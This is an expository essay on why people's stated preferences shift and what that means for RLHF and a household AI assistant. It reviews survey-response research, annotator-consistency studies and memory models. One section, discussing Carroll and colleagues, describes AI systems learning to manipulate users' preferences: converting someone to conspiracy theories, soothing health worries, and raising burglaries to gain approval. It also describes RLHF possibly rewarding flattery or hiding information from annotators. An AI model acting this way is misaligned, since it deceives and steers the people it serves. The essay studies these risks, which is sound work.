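With *p*₀ = 0.5, *f* = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the probability rises to 0.53. A reward model that fits this exactly will score the comforting response about 0.12 higher than the alternative. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the odds of the comforting response over the alternative grow by a factor of

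exp(0.12/*k*)

where *k* is the strength of the penalty. If *k* is 0.1, the odds more than triple. So a small but consistent bias could have a considerable effect, at least if the training behaves as the formula assumes.

Hiring more raters would not remove the shift if they all worked under the same conditions, and it might add less information than it seems to. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If raters in the same group resemble each other modestly (a correlation of 0.1), all 1,000 together provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

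All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured *f* or δ. The evidence that data workers suffer psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot responses. Annotators may also favour comforting responses to distressed users because they think those responses are better, regardless of the annotators' own mental state.

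Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions that could count against their hypothesis if they fail. The most direct is that annotators' preference for validating responses grows with the amount of distressing content they have seen. Testing this requires records that companies keep private. The other predictions are about the finished models. For example, the comforting style should be strong in conversations about trauma and loneliness and nearly absent when someone asks for a fact.

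They also plan a pilot study in which three versions of one open language model answer 200 prompts. The pilot would test whether their measures of comforting language work, but it could not show why a model uses such language. The cause is even harder to identify here because another language model provided the preference ratings for part of the training. To find out whether strain changes people's labels, researchers would have to follow the same annotators over time or randomly vary what they read before they choose. Such an experiment would need ethical review because it could distress the participants.

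## Is a changed answer a change of mind, an error or a sign that there was no preference?

In March, Sam tells the assistant that he would like guests to be able to stay on weeknights. In April, he says he wouldn't. Tiredness or the previous question could have affected either answer, but the assistant still has to decide how to interpret the change. Sam may have changed his mind, given one answer by mistake, or never had a preference. Political scientists have argued about these possibilities since the 1960s, because voters' answers to policy questions change in much the same way.

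### Three explanations

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) argued that many people have no opinion on the issues politicians debate. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, and the answers from different years correlated only weakly. But the correlations over four years were typically as high as those over two, even though people had more time to change their minds. Converse found that a "black-and-white" model could fit the data. In this model, some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else guesses afresh each time, so nobody changes their mind. Such a guess is a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question.

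In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) instead attributed changed answers to vague questions and response categories. When his model allowed for this vagueness, nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study disappeared. He also noted that Converse's questions had needed rewording for members of Congress, who found the simple versions hard to answer. On this account, Sam has a steady opinion about guests, but his answers differed because in March he was thinking of his girlfriend and in April of a cousin who stays for a week.

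Calling a changed answer a change of mind or an error assumes that the person had a preference before being asked. Slovic (1995) argued that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, connect this idea with experiments in which people chose one option over another but rated the other higher. In similar experiments, people chose differently depending on whether they read about a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

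| | Non-attitude | Measurement error | Constructed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why Sam said yes, then no | He had no view and guessed | He has a steady view, but the question was vague or he slipped | He put together an answer from what was on his mind |
| What his average answer means | Nothing about guests | An estimate of his view | A mixture that depends on when and how the assistant asked |
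| What the assistant should do | Stop treating his answers as a preference | Clarify the question and ask again | Ask about the situation in which the answer will apply |

### How a third round separates error from change

Zaller and Feldman point out that two rounds of questions are not enough to distinguish a change of mind from an error, because either would make the answers differ. A third round helps because real changes add up, so they weaken the correlation between the first and third rounds more than the correlations between neighbouring rounds. Random errors weaken the correlation between any two rounds by the same proportion, however far apart the rounds are.

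Heise turned this into a method in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation* (1969). Let ρ be the reliability of the answers, meaning the share of the differences between people's answers that comes from real differences between them. Let *s*₁₂ be the correlation between people's real positions in rounds 1 and 2, and *s*₂₃ the same for rounds 2 and 3. The correlations between the actual answers are then

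*r*₁₂ = ρ*s*₁₂, *r*₂₃ = ρ*s*₂₃ and *r*₁₃ = ρ*s*₁₂*s*₂₃

and solving these equations gives

ρ = *r*₁₂*r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃, *s*₁₂ = *r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃ and *s*₂₃ = *r*₁₃ / *r*₁₂.

Suppose the company that makes the assistant asks 1,000 users how much they want quiet after eleven, in three successive months. Their answers correlate at 0.60 between neighbouring months and at 0.54 between the first and third. Reliability is then 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.54 = 0.67, and the stability of people's real positions from one month to the next is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from error, though someone who saw only the 0.60 might think that tastes change a lot in a month. If the correlation between the first and third months had also been 0.60, the estimate of real change would have been zero, and if it had been 0.36, the estimate of error would have been zero.

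These results depend on several assumptions. Errors in one round must be unrelated to errors in the others and to people's real positions. Reliability must stay the same from round to round. Once we know where a person stood in the second round, knowing where they stood in the first must not help predict how they change afterwards. The people who drop out must not differ from those who stay.

The first assumption fails if users remember last month's answer and repeat it. The correlations between neighbouring months might then rise to 0.68 while the third correlation stays at 0.54. The formulas would give a reliability of 0.86 and a stability of 0.79, so the answers would look more dependable and the preferences more changeable than they are.

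Preferences that change and then change back cause a different problem. Some users may want quiet in winter, not in summer, and again the next winter. If their answers correlate at 0.50 between neighbouring seasons and 0.70 between the two winters, the estimated stability is 1.4, which is impossible for a correlation. The researcher can see that this estimate is wrong, but a milder seasonal change would produce a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

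Reliability can also change between rounds. If practice makes people's answers steadier, the third round will contain less error than the first. Reliability also rises when people's real opinions move further apart, even if their errors stay the same size. Achen assumed constant errors instead of constant reliability, but conceded that his assumptions probably failed at the ends of the scale, where an answer can only be wrong in one direction. As a check, he merged the response categories into three, which should have made this problem worse, but the results hardly changed.

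The method also doesn't measure accuracy, so Joel's mistaken ten o'clock rule would count as perfectly reliable. Because the correlations are calculated across many people, they can show that users' tastes are mostly steady, but not whether Sam is an exception.

According to Zaller and Feldman, panel surveys with three and five rounds strongly suggest that almost all the instability in political answers is random rather than real change. Some of the instability depends on the questions. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five three-round American surveys and found that those with more response options tended to be more reliable.

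### Some people guessing, or everyone slipping

Random instability could come from guessing or from slips, and Heise's method treats both as error. Suppose opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split. In one population, 64% of people always give their real opinion and 36% toss a coin each round. In another, everyone has an opinion, but each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. The correlation between any two rounds is 0.64 in both populations, and each possible sequence of answers over three rounds is as common in one as in the other.

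| | 36% guess, the rest never slip | Everyone slips 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers in two rounds | 18% | 18% |
| Same answer in all three rounds | 73% | 73% |
| Two yeses and two noes in four rounds | 13.5% | 4.9% |

Distinguishing a change of mind from an error or a lack of preference takes a fourth round of asking. In Study Two by Boerstler and colleagues, people who came to all ten sessions judged the same pair of kidney patients twenty times. Too many participants never changed their answer for everyone to have had the same error rate, and too many changed it only occasionally for guessing to explain all the instability.

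Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both explanations as the main cause of changed answers. In 53 online surveys, an average of 23% of respondents gave a different answer when the same two-option question was repeated in the same survey. That figure would require 46% of respondents to guess, or all of them to choose the wrong option by mistake about 13% of the time. Few respondents can have changed their minds in the moments between the two answers.

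They argue against Converse that thousands of studies have found systematic patterns in people's attitudes, and that even determined persuasion usually fails to change those attitudes. This evidence shows that many people have real opinions on major issues, but not that nearly everyone does, because a pattern among people with opinions would still be visible, if weaker, when a large minority guessed.

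Jenke and King disagree with Achen. They ran four experiments that compared questions from an American election survey with improved versions. With the improved versions, instability rose slightly in two experiments and fell by slightly more in the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant. They explain that a better question can remove a bias without making answers steadier. For example, adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion would shift the answers, but by about the same amount each time. They also estimate that between 11% and 33% of voters in a 1948 study changed their answer within a month, so decades of better questionnaires don't seem to have made answers steadier. But that range is too wide to rule out a considerable improvement, and four rewordings can't rule out that some questions are too vague.

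Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning that people's answers vary even when they know what they prefer and the question is clear. If they are right, Sam has a preference and asking him several times would help the assistant find it, much as in Achen's explanation.

### Do annotators have preferences at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues ask this about the ratings used in RLHF. Researchers debate how to combine the preferences of annotators who disagree, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the first step should be to establish whether the answers are preferences. They sort answers into four categories and recommend a different treatment for each. To test the idea, they looked for contradictions in two datasets. In PRISM, people rate chatbots' responses in conversations, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful requests to a chatbot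 are. Both use a scale up to 100.

The clearest evidence is 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person rated the same response, from the same model to the same message, at least 15 points differently. The differences ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. The researchers assigned each case to a category:

| Category | Cases | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
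| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the rating task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good, rated 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

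These percentages do not estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. To estimate that, we would need to know how many identical responses people rated the same way twice. The inconsistent ratings could also have other explanations. Someone might rate a greeting 50 the first time because it is unremarkable and 100 the next because nothing is wrong with it. A reply that fits one conversation may also be out of place in another.

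Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They take the link between content and category as support for their scheme, but this reasoning is partly circular, because they used the content to decide whether a stable preference was plausible. Only four cases involved ethical or political questions, and they classified none of these as a non-attitude. The 44 cases therefore do little to support the paper's claim that these failures are common in the value judgements that matter most for AI alignment.

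The broader rates of inconsistency are harder to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar prompts that the same annotator had rated and counted any difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. For PRISM, they report 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (19.9%), but an appendix gives 24,138 out of 43,933 (54.9%) at the same similarity threshold. The higher figure fits better with their reported average difference of 23.7 points across all pairs. If the lower figure were right, the inconsistent pairs would have to differ by nearly 59 points on average.

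Neither rate is a good measure of unreliability, because the researchers matched only the prompts, and only 65 of the 136 pairs also had the same response. Someone who rates a good answer 80 and a poor answer to the same question 40 is not contradicting themselves.

In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 comparisons (35.7%) were inconsistent by the same standard. The comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair differ. For four of the pairs, PluriHarms predicts a higher rating for one prompt, for instance because it asks for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. In 106 comparisons, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in the predicted direction, so a careful annotator should have produced over 40% of the supposed inconsistencies.

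The other three pairs are a fairer test because the researchers judged the two prompts in each to be the same request in different words. Here the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator rated two requests for unsafe changes to a nuclear reactor 100 and 0. But the two requests' average ratings also differed (79.6 and 64.7), which random guessing would not explain. The wording may have influenced many annotators in the same direction, or they may have seen a real difference that the researcher who judged the pair missed.

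### The flipped verdicts

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis uses a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme / expected variance for random sets of the same annotator's ratings

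A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency isn't just noise, because less consistent annotators tended to judge harm more leniently.

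But prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, and an annotator who notices this will have a higher ratio. Suppose a strict annotator rates five prompts about weapons 95, 100, 100, 100 and 100, while a lenient one rates them 40, 60, 70, 85 and 100. The variance is 4 for the first and 424 for the second, yet both might give the same ratings next week. Strict annotators rate harmful prompts near the top of the scale, so those ratings cannot vary much. Dividing by the annotator's overall variance corrects for a general habit of using a narrow range, but not for this limit at the top of the scale. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect strictness rather than reliability.

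Ghafouri and colleagues counted reversals by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and taking a majority vote, with ratings above 50 counting as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. They don't say which count the 18.6% comes from. It could be 17 reversals among about 91 prompts, or the combined 28 among about 150. If the 18.6% is the combined figure, removing the inconsistent annotators would reverse only about 11% of verdicts.

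The claimed 13.2-point rise in average ratings from this filtering also looks too high, because 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half should move the overall average by about half that gap. Any split that separates strict annotators from lenient ones would reverse some close verdicts, so the reversals do not show that the lenient annotators were wrong.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of noise would not be enough, because the four categories need different treatment and a single noise model would confuse an answer that contains no information with one that depends on the wording. This is a fair point in principle, but they concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same in the data. They also argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistency, since it persists among annotators who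 pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. They found that annotators' backgrounds and attitudes hardly predicted the inconsistency, so screening out particular groups would not help.

The paper argues that current methods may not work well enough, because errors that depend on wording may not average out. It also argues that repeating even a few items would be informative, which addresses the possible objection that testing every answer would cost too much. It does not establish how common the problem is or whether filtering annotators would produce better reward models. Its case for repeating some items is stronger than its estimates of how many answers are not preferences.

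### Which answer should a system follow?

Even when people have preferences, a system has to decide how to act on conflicting answers. It could follow the latest answer, the earliest, an average, or the one the person endorses on reflection. The right choice depends on why the answers differ.

If Sam makes occasional slips, an average of his answers will be closer to his view than any single answer. If he has changed his mind, the average will be out of date. Suppose he has said yes for months, each answer has a 10% chance of being a slip, and the assistant puts the chance that he has since changed his mind at 5%. After one no, the chance of a real change is

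(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

and after two noes in a row it is about 81%. So the assistant should not drop the rule after the first no, but it has good reason to after the second. This calculation fails if both noes have the same passing cause, such as a bad week at work.

If Sam constructs his answer each time, averaging his answers doesn't recover an earlier preference, because he had none. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses an option in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that training on that preference can be reasonable. But the percentage depends on which contexts a researcher includes. If the assistant always asks Sam about guests after a noisy evening, its results will show only what he prefers after noisy evenings.

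Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in people's answers, such as those that come from experience and reflection, from arbitrary ones due to tiredness, lapses of attention or bias. They argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones. They suggest that people who keep weighing many features and changing their answers may not have formed a preference yet, in which case the system should keep asking and wait. Alternatively, these people may prefer to think each case through afresh, in which case the system could follow their current preferences while pointing out where they contradict themselves.

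Choices alone cannot show whether a person changed their mind, made an error or had no preference to begin with, and asking for reasons helps only if people know their reasons. Somebody also has to decide which changes of mind count as legitimate. If Sam starts objecting to weeknight guests after a month of poor sleep, he may have learned how much sleep matters to him, or he may just be tired.

Letting Sam consider both answers and choose between them avoids some of these problems, because it respects his own judgement of which one was a mistake. But he might also change that judgement a month later.

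### When the system can change the preference

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Neither request is necessarily a mistake. If the assistant always follows her latest request, she can't use it to hold herself to a decision, but if it always follows her earliest, it will ignore any change of mind.

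The assistant could also affect what Alice wants. If developers train it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then be satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model of decision-making over time, in which an agent takes actions and collects rewards. In their version, the reward function *R* depends on the person's state of mind θ, and the agent's actions can change θ. If the agent counts each moment by the person's view at that moment, it maximises

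*R*θ₀ + *R*θ₁ + *R*θ₂ + …

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first showing, which he values at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he values each later showing at 100. After three showings the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and it keeps rising with each further showing, so the system does best by converting him.

If the system counts only Bob's initial view, it will leave him alone. But if he was already a believer when the developers measured his preferences, it will keep him a believer and bring him back if he starts to have doubts. Measuring his preferences again may not help, because he will say he wants to stay as he is. Following the initial view can also make a person miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and a system that acts on this ambition will push him into a life he comes to hate.

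Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system and find a problem with each:

| What the system aims for | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's view at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Approval of the whole outcome by the person's final view | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Satisfaction by the person's initial view | Can lock in a view the person would have outgrown |
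| Satisfaction by the views the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people develop better views than those |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without affecting how views develop | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Can still reward influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Satisfaction by one view that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose that view |
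| An outcome no worse than inaction by any view the person could come to hold | May permit only inaction |

They see standard RLHF as close to the second goal, because annotators judge a response after reading it. Without precautions, training may therefore reward a model for flattering annotators or hiding information from them. The comparison rests on simplifications, and the small examples show what a system would have reason to do, but they don't measure how often real systems do it. The goals that refer to life without the system also depend on specifying what that life would be, which is hard when an assistant has run a household for years.

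The risk could arise in the flat without any elaborate plan. If Ruth is more willing to accept the hall camera after hearing about burglaries, an assistant rewarded for her approval could learn to mention burglaries first. Her answers would become steadier and more favourable, and they would score better on a test of reliability. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single goal is best when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

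### Should preferences be the target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking of options leaves out much of what matters to a person. Some values may also have no common scale. Ruth may care about Joel's sleep and about her friends feeling welcome without having a fixed rate of exchange between the two, so designers would have to invent one to write a single reward function. The theory of rational choice also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, since it applies equally well to a wish to hurt someone.

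In their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. When Alice asks for fast food, a general-purpose assistant would consider not only which of her preferences counts but also what a good assistant owes someone who has asked for help resisting such requests. The tenants could agree that the assistant may play whatever music Sam last asked for, but must check with all four of them before changing a rule about guests or the camera.

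Relying on shared standards makes the system depend less on any one answer, but the assistant still has to ask Ruth whether she wants her tea now. The standards also have to come from people's reports of what they consider appropriate, and those reports can be vague, unstable or wrong too. The advantage is that several people can check and correct a shared standard, which they can't do with Sam's own preferences.

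## How does memory produce an answer?

Sam answers the system's questions mostly from memory. Psychologists and political scientists have built models of how people do this. The models explain how an attentive, sincere person can answer the same question differently at different times, and some predict how often this will happen.

### From question to reply

Tourangeau and Rasinski distinguished four steps in answering a question: understanding it, retrieving relevant information, forming a judgement and choosing a response. Each step involves several smaller tasks. Effortmark's *Book review* of *The Psychology of Survey Response*, by Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000), lists some of them. To understand a question, people have to pay attention to it, work out what information it requires, and connect its key words with things they know. To retrieve an answer, they choose a way of searching,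 recall particular events or general knowledge, and fill in missing details.

Suppose the assistant asks Sam how many nights guests stayed last month. He first has to decide whether his girlfriend counts as a guest. He can then try to remember each visit, or take a typical week and multiply by four. He may forget a visit if he counts, or include one that never happened if he multiplies. He then has to judge whether his total sounds right and fit it to the options, which might be "none", "one to three" and "four or more". He could say "one to three" on Monday and "four or more" on Friday just because he counted the first time and multiplied the second.

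If the assistant asks Sam whether he would like guests to be able to stay on weeknights, his answer depends on which reasons he thinks of and how he combines them, because he has nothing to count.

The four steps help locate errors, but they don't determine which memories a person will find. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) concluded that the approach still leads to useful research but neglects motivation and social influences, which are partly covered by research on satisficing and on interviews as conversations.

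### Answering from a few reasons

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed a more specific model, in which most people hold reasons for favouring each side of most issues. They call these reasons considerations. In the model, people answer a question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Which considerations come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to think of one they have thought about recently.

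Suppose 70% of Sam's considerations favour weeknight guests. If he answers from the first one he thinks of, he will say yes 70% of the time, and two answers will differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If he thinks of three and goes with the majority, he will say yes with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

and two answers will differ 34% of the time. With five considerations, the figure falls to 27%.

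| Considerations that favour yes | Answers differ: one retrieved | Three retrieved | Five retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% | 46% | 43% |
| 70% | 42% | 34% | 27% |
| 90% | 18% | 5% | 2% |

So thinking harder should make answers more stable. It helps a lot if Sam leans clearly to one side and hardly at all if he is nearly torn. If his considerations are evenly split, it doesn't help, because he is equally likely to give either answer however long he thinks.

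The table assumes that each consideration comes to mind independently of the others, but one thought often leads to similar ones. If Sam first remembers a noisy guest, he may then remember the queue for the bathroom and the empty fridge. If his first thought always determined the rest, five considerations would give him the same 42% as one.

Zaller and Feldman tested their model with an American telephone survey that asked people the same three policy questions twice, a month apart. One question was whether the government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living. Just after answering, half of the respondents explained what had gone through their minds. The other half discussed the main ideas in the question before they answered.

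As the model predicts, people with consistent considerations gave more stable answers. Among those who explained their answers afterwards, people whose comments all favoured the same side across both interviews gave the same answer both times in 87% to 96% of cases, depending on the question. People whose comments were evenly balanced did so in 50% to 59% of cases, though there were only 7 to 11 of them per question.

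Part of this pattern may be circular. Someone who has to explain a yes in May and a no in June will naturally give a reason for yes the first time and a reason for no the second. The respondents who commented before answering provide a fairer test, because they weren't yet defending an answer. The difference was smaller for them. The figures were 73% to 88% for people with consistent comments and 54% to 63% for people with balanced ones.

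People often hold conflicting considerations without noticing. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), an earlier paper on the same survey, Zaller and Feldman report that among respondents who commented first, about two-thirds gave reasons on both sides over the two interviews, but far fewer did so within a single interview. In May, one teacher wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Conflict within one interview hardly predicted whether a person's answer would change. If household questions work the same way, the assistant can't find out whether Sam's answer will last by asking whether he feels torn.

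The teacher seems to have taken the question to be about schools the first time and about the size of government the second. Zaller and Feldman therefore suggest that differences in how people interpret a question contribute more to instability than differences in what they then retrieve. Their earlier paper also found, though not conclusively, that one dominant consideration explained people's answers somewhat better than an average of several. If one consideration does dominate, the first column of figures in the table is the most realistic.

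The model's prediction about effort held up badly. According to the model, people who discussed the question first should have given more stable answers, because they thought of more considerations. But among the respondents who knew least about politics, those who discussed the question first gave less stable answers, with correlations between the two interviews of 0.43 to 0.53, compared with 0.56 to 0.79 for those who did not. Among the best informed, there was no clear difference.

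The comparison was not quite fair, because only the people who answered straight away were explicitly offered the option of saying they had no interest in the issue. Among the least informed, 38% of that group gave no opinion, compared with 4% of the group that discussed the question first. The discussion group therefore included more people with little to say. But Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which people who analysed their reasons gave less reliable reports of their attitudes. When people search for reasons, they may find the ones that are easy to put into words and miss feelings that normally guide them. An answer based on several unrepresentative considerations can be less reliable than an answer based on one typical consideration.

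Sam may also answer without searching for reasons. If he formed an opinion about guests when he moved in and has updated it after each visit, he can recall it. Zaller and Feldman accept that a complete model would have to include such stored judgements, but doubt that people keep them for most policy questions. Household questions are fewer and come up more often, so people may be more likely to have stored opinions about them. Zaller later acknowledged that the version of the model in his 1992 book overlooks less conventional attitudes that are harder to shape.

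### Recent and frequent thoughts

If every consideration were equally likely to come to mind, the kidney participants would have changed their answers to the obvious pairs far more often than they did. Some considerations must come to mind more easily than others. A standard equation from ACT-R, a computer model of human thought developed by John Anderson and colleagues, describes how the strength of a memory depends on past use:

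*A* = ln(*t*₁⁻ᵈ + *t*₂⁻ᵈ + … + *t*ₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the times since each occasion on which the person used the memory, and *d* is the rate at which the effect of a use fades. Researchers usually set *d* to 0.5, so a use *t* days ago contributes 1/√*t*. The probability of retrieving the memory is then

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp[(τ − *A*)/*s*])

where τ is the strength at which retrieval succeeds half the time and *s* is the amount of random variation.

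Suppose a guest kept Ruth awake last night. She also likes having her sister to stay, and thought so during each of her sister's last five visits, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days ago. This evening, about a day after the noise, her memory of it has a strength of ln(1) = 0. Her memories of the pleasant visits have a combined strength of ln(0.32 + 0.22 + 0.18 + 0.16 + 0.14) = 0.02. With illustrative values of −0.5 for τ and 0.5 for *s*, Ruth has a 73% chance of thinking of the noise and a 74% chance of thinking of her sister, so the one bad night is about as likely to come to mind as the five earlier visits. A week later, the chance has fallen to 25% for the noise but only to 68% for her sister.

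Wixted and Ebbesen (1991), in *On the Form of Forgetting*, tested how quickly people forgot words over seconds and faces over up to two weeks. A power function, such as *t*⁻ᵈ, fitted the results better than the other curves they tried, including an exponential. Memory fades quickly at first and then ever more slowly, so old visits still affect what people remember.

The equation doesn't account well for the effects of spacing. It makes every use fade at the same rate, so it predicts that, for a given time since the last use, uses close together always leave a stronger memory than uses far apart. But when Pavlik and Anderson (2005) taught people Japanese vocabulary, widely spaced practice produced better recall on a later day. They changed the equation so that a use fades faster if the memory was already strong at the time. On this version, the assistant will do more to fix Ruth's reasons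 in her memory by asking her about guests once a month than by asking five times in one evening.

### Which side people think of first

According to query theory, people's answers depend on the order in which they think of their considerations, which wouldn't matter if they simply averaged them. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan developed this theory to explain why people ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it. They proposed that people break a decision into questions to themselves and look for answers to one question at a time, usually starting with reasons for keeping things as they are. The first search then makes the second less successful, an effect that memory researchers call output interference. *Dynamic memory searches* (2021) summarises experiments in which recalling some of the items linked to a cue made it harder to recall the others.

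Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, tested this with gift certificates. They offered some participants $50 today and asked how much they would need to be willing to wait three months. They offered others $75 in three months and asked how little they would accept to have it today. Both groups were trading money now for more money later. The researchers calculated how much one dollar in a year was worth to each person today:

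δ = (amount today / equivalent amount in three months)⁴

The average annual discount factor was 0.34 for people who considered waiting and 0.57 for people who considered speeding things up. This means $50 today is worth about as much as $65 in three months to the first group and $58 to the second. Reasons to take the money now came to mind earlier for the people who considered waiting, and made up 39% of their thoughts, compared with 28% in the other group.

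In a second experiment, Weber and colleagues told 112 people which option to list reasons for first. When people used the order that had come naturally in the first experiment, the averages were 0.28 and 0.63. In the opposite order, they were 0.41 and 0.48, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence that order affects choices, because the researchers assigned the order.

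But if order were the whole explanation, reversing it should have reversed the difference rather than just removed it. Weber and colleagues suggest that people had silently asked themselves the questions in the usual order before listing any reasons. That may be true, but the theory will be hard to refute if it can explain any partial effect this way.

Other experiments have also found partial effects. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (2020), Wall, Crookes and colleagues studied choices between a certain outcome and a gamble in an imaginary epidemic. People listed arguments for the certain option earlier when the outcomes were worded as gains than when they were worded as losses, and controlling their first arguments weakened the effect of the wording. *A meta-analysis of query theory* (2025) puts the average effect of such wording on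 choices at 0.92 standard deviations, and at 0.39 when researchers controlled the order of people's thoughts. So order seems to account for more than half of the effect, but much of it remains unexplained.

If people construct preferences from memory, weaker memories should make their choices less consistent. Nitsch and Kalenscher (2021), in *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, showed students a tilted cube for five seconds and, after a delay of up to 30 seconds, had them choose the most similar of five others. No cube matched perfectly, so participants had to weigh tilt in one direction against tilt in the other. Longer delays weakened their memory of the cube but did not make their choices less consistent. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the task was so hard that participants were no more consistent than someone choosing at random, and random choices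 cannot become less consistent.

Nitsch and Kalenscher describe an experiment by Levin and colleagues that involved more familiar choices. People aged 65 or over rated foods and then chose between them. Those with poorer memories more often chose a food they had rated lower, but they were no more likely to contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Poor memory may therefore make people's choices differ more from what they say they prefer, without making those choices less consistent with each other.

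If people do start with reasons for keeping things as they are, an existing household rule has an advantage. Spälti, Brandt and Zeelenberg (2017), in *Memory retrieval processes help explain the incumbency advantage*, found that people choosing between politicians tended to think first about the one already in office, and that changing the order of their thoughts altered how strongly they favoured the incumbent. If the assistant has mistakenly recorded that guests may not stay on weeknights and asks Sam whether to change the rule, Sam may think first of reasons to keep it, and the mistake could go uncorrected.

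### What people compare it with

Ratings raise a further problem, because Marta may know exactly how long a guest stayed and still not know whether to call it "long". Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by Sampling*, proposed that people judge a quantity by comparing it with a small sample of others, some from memory and some from what is in front of them. Its value depends on how many it beats:

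subjective value = number of smaller items in the sample / number of items in the sample

Suppose Marta has to rate a three-night visit. If she recalls visits of one, one, two and seven nights, three nights is longer than three of the four, so the rating is 0.75. If she recalls visits of two, five, seven and ten nights, it is longer than only one of them, so the rating is 0.25. Her memory of the three-night visit and her feelings about guests are the same both times.

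Walasek and Stewart (2015) tested this idea with coin-toss gambles in which people could win one amount or lose another. In one condition, the possible gains went up to $40 but the losses only up to $20. A $20 loss was therefore among the largest losses people saw, while many gains were larger than $20, and people appeared to give losses more weight than gains. When the researchers swapped the ranges, people appeared to give gains more weight. Loss aversion, which many economists treat as a stable trait, seemed to depend on the amounts used in the experiment.

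André and de Langhe (2021) pointed out that people in different conditions had judged different gambles. When they compared only the gambles that appeared in every condition, the pattern disappeared. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart replied that the range of amounts still affected which gambles people accepted, but conceded that the usual measure of loss aversion was unreliable. The criticism weakens this test of decision by sampling more than it weakens the general idea that people judge by comparison.

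### What to expect when the assistant asks again

All these models suggest that recent events will sway answers. In Ruth's case, the assistant would get a more negative answer about guests the evening after the noise than a week later, even though her experiences would be the same. If the noise woke all four tenants, they may all object that evening. The assistant should not treat their objections as four independent opinions, because one event brought the same consideration to mind for everyone.

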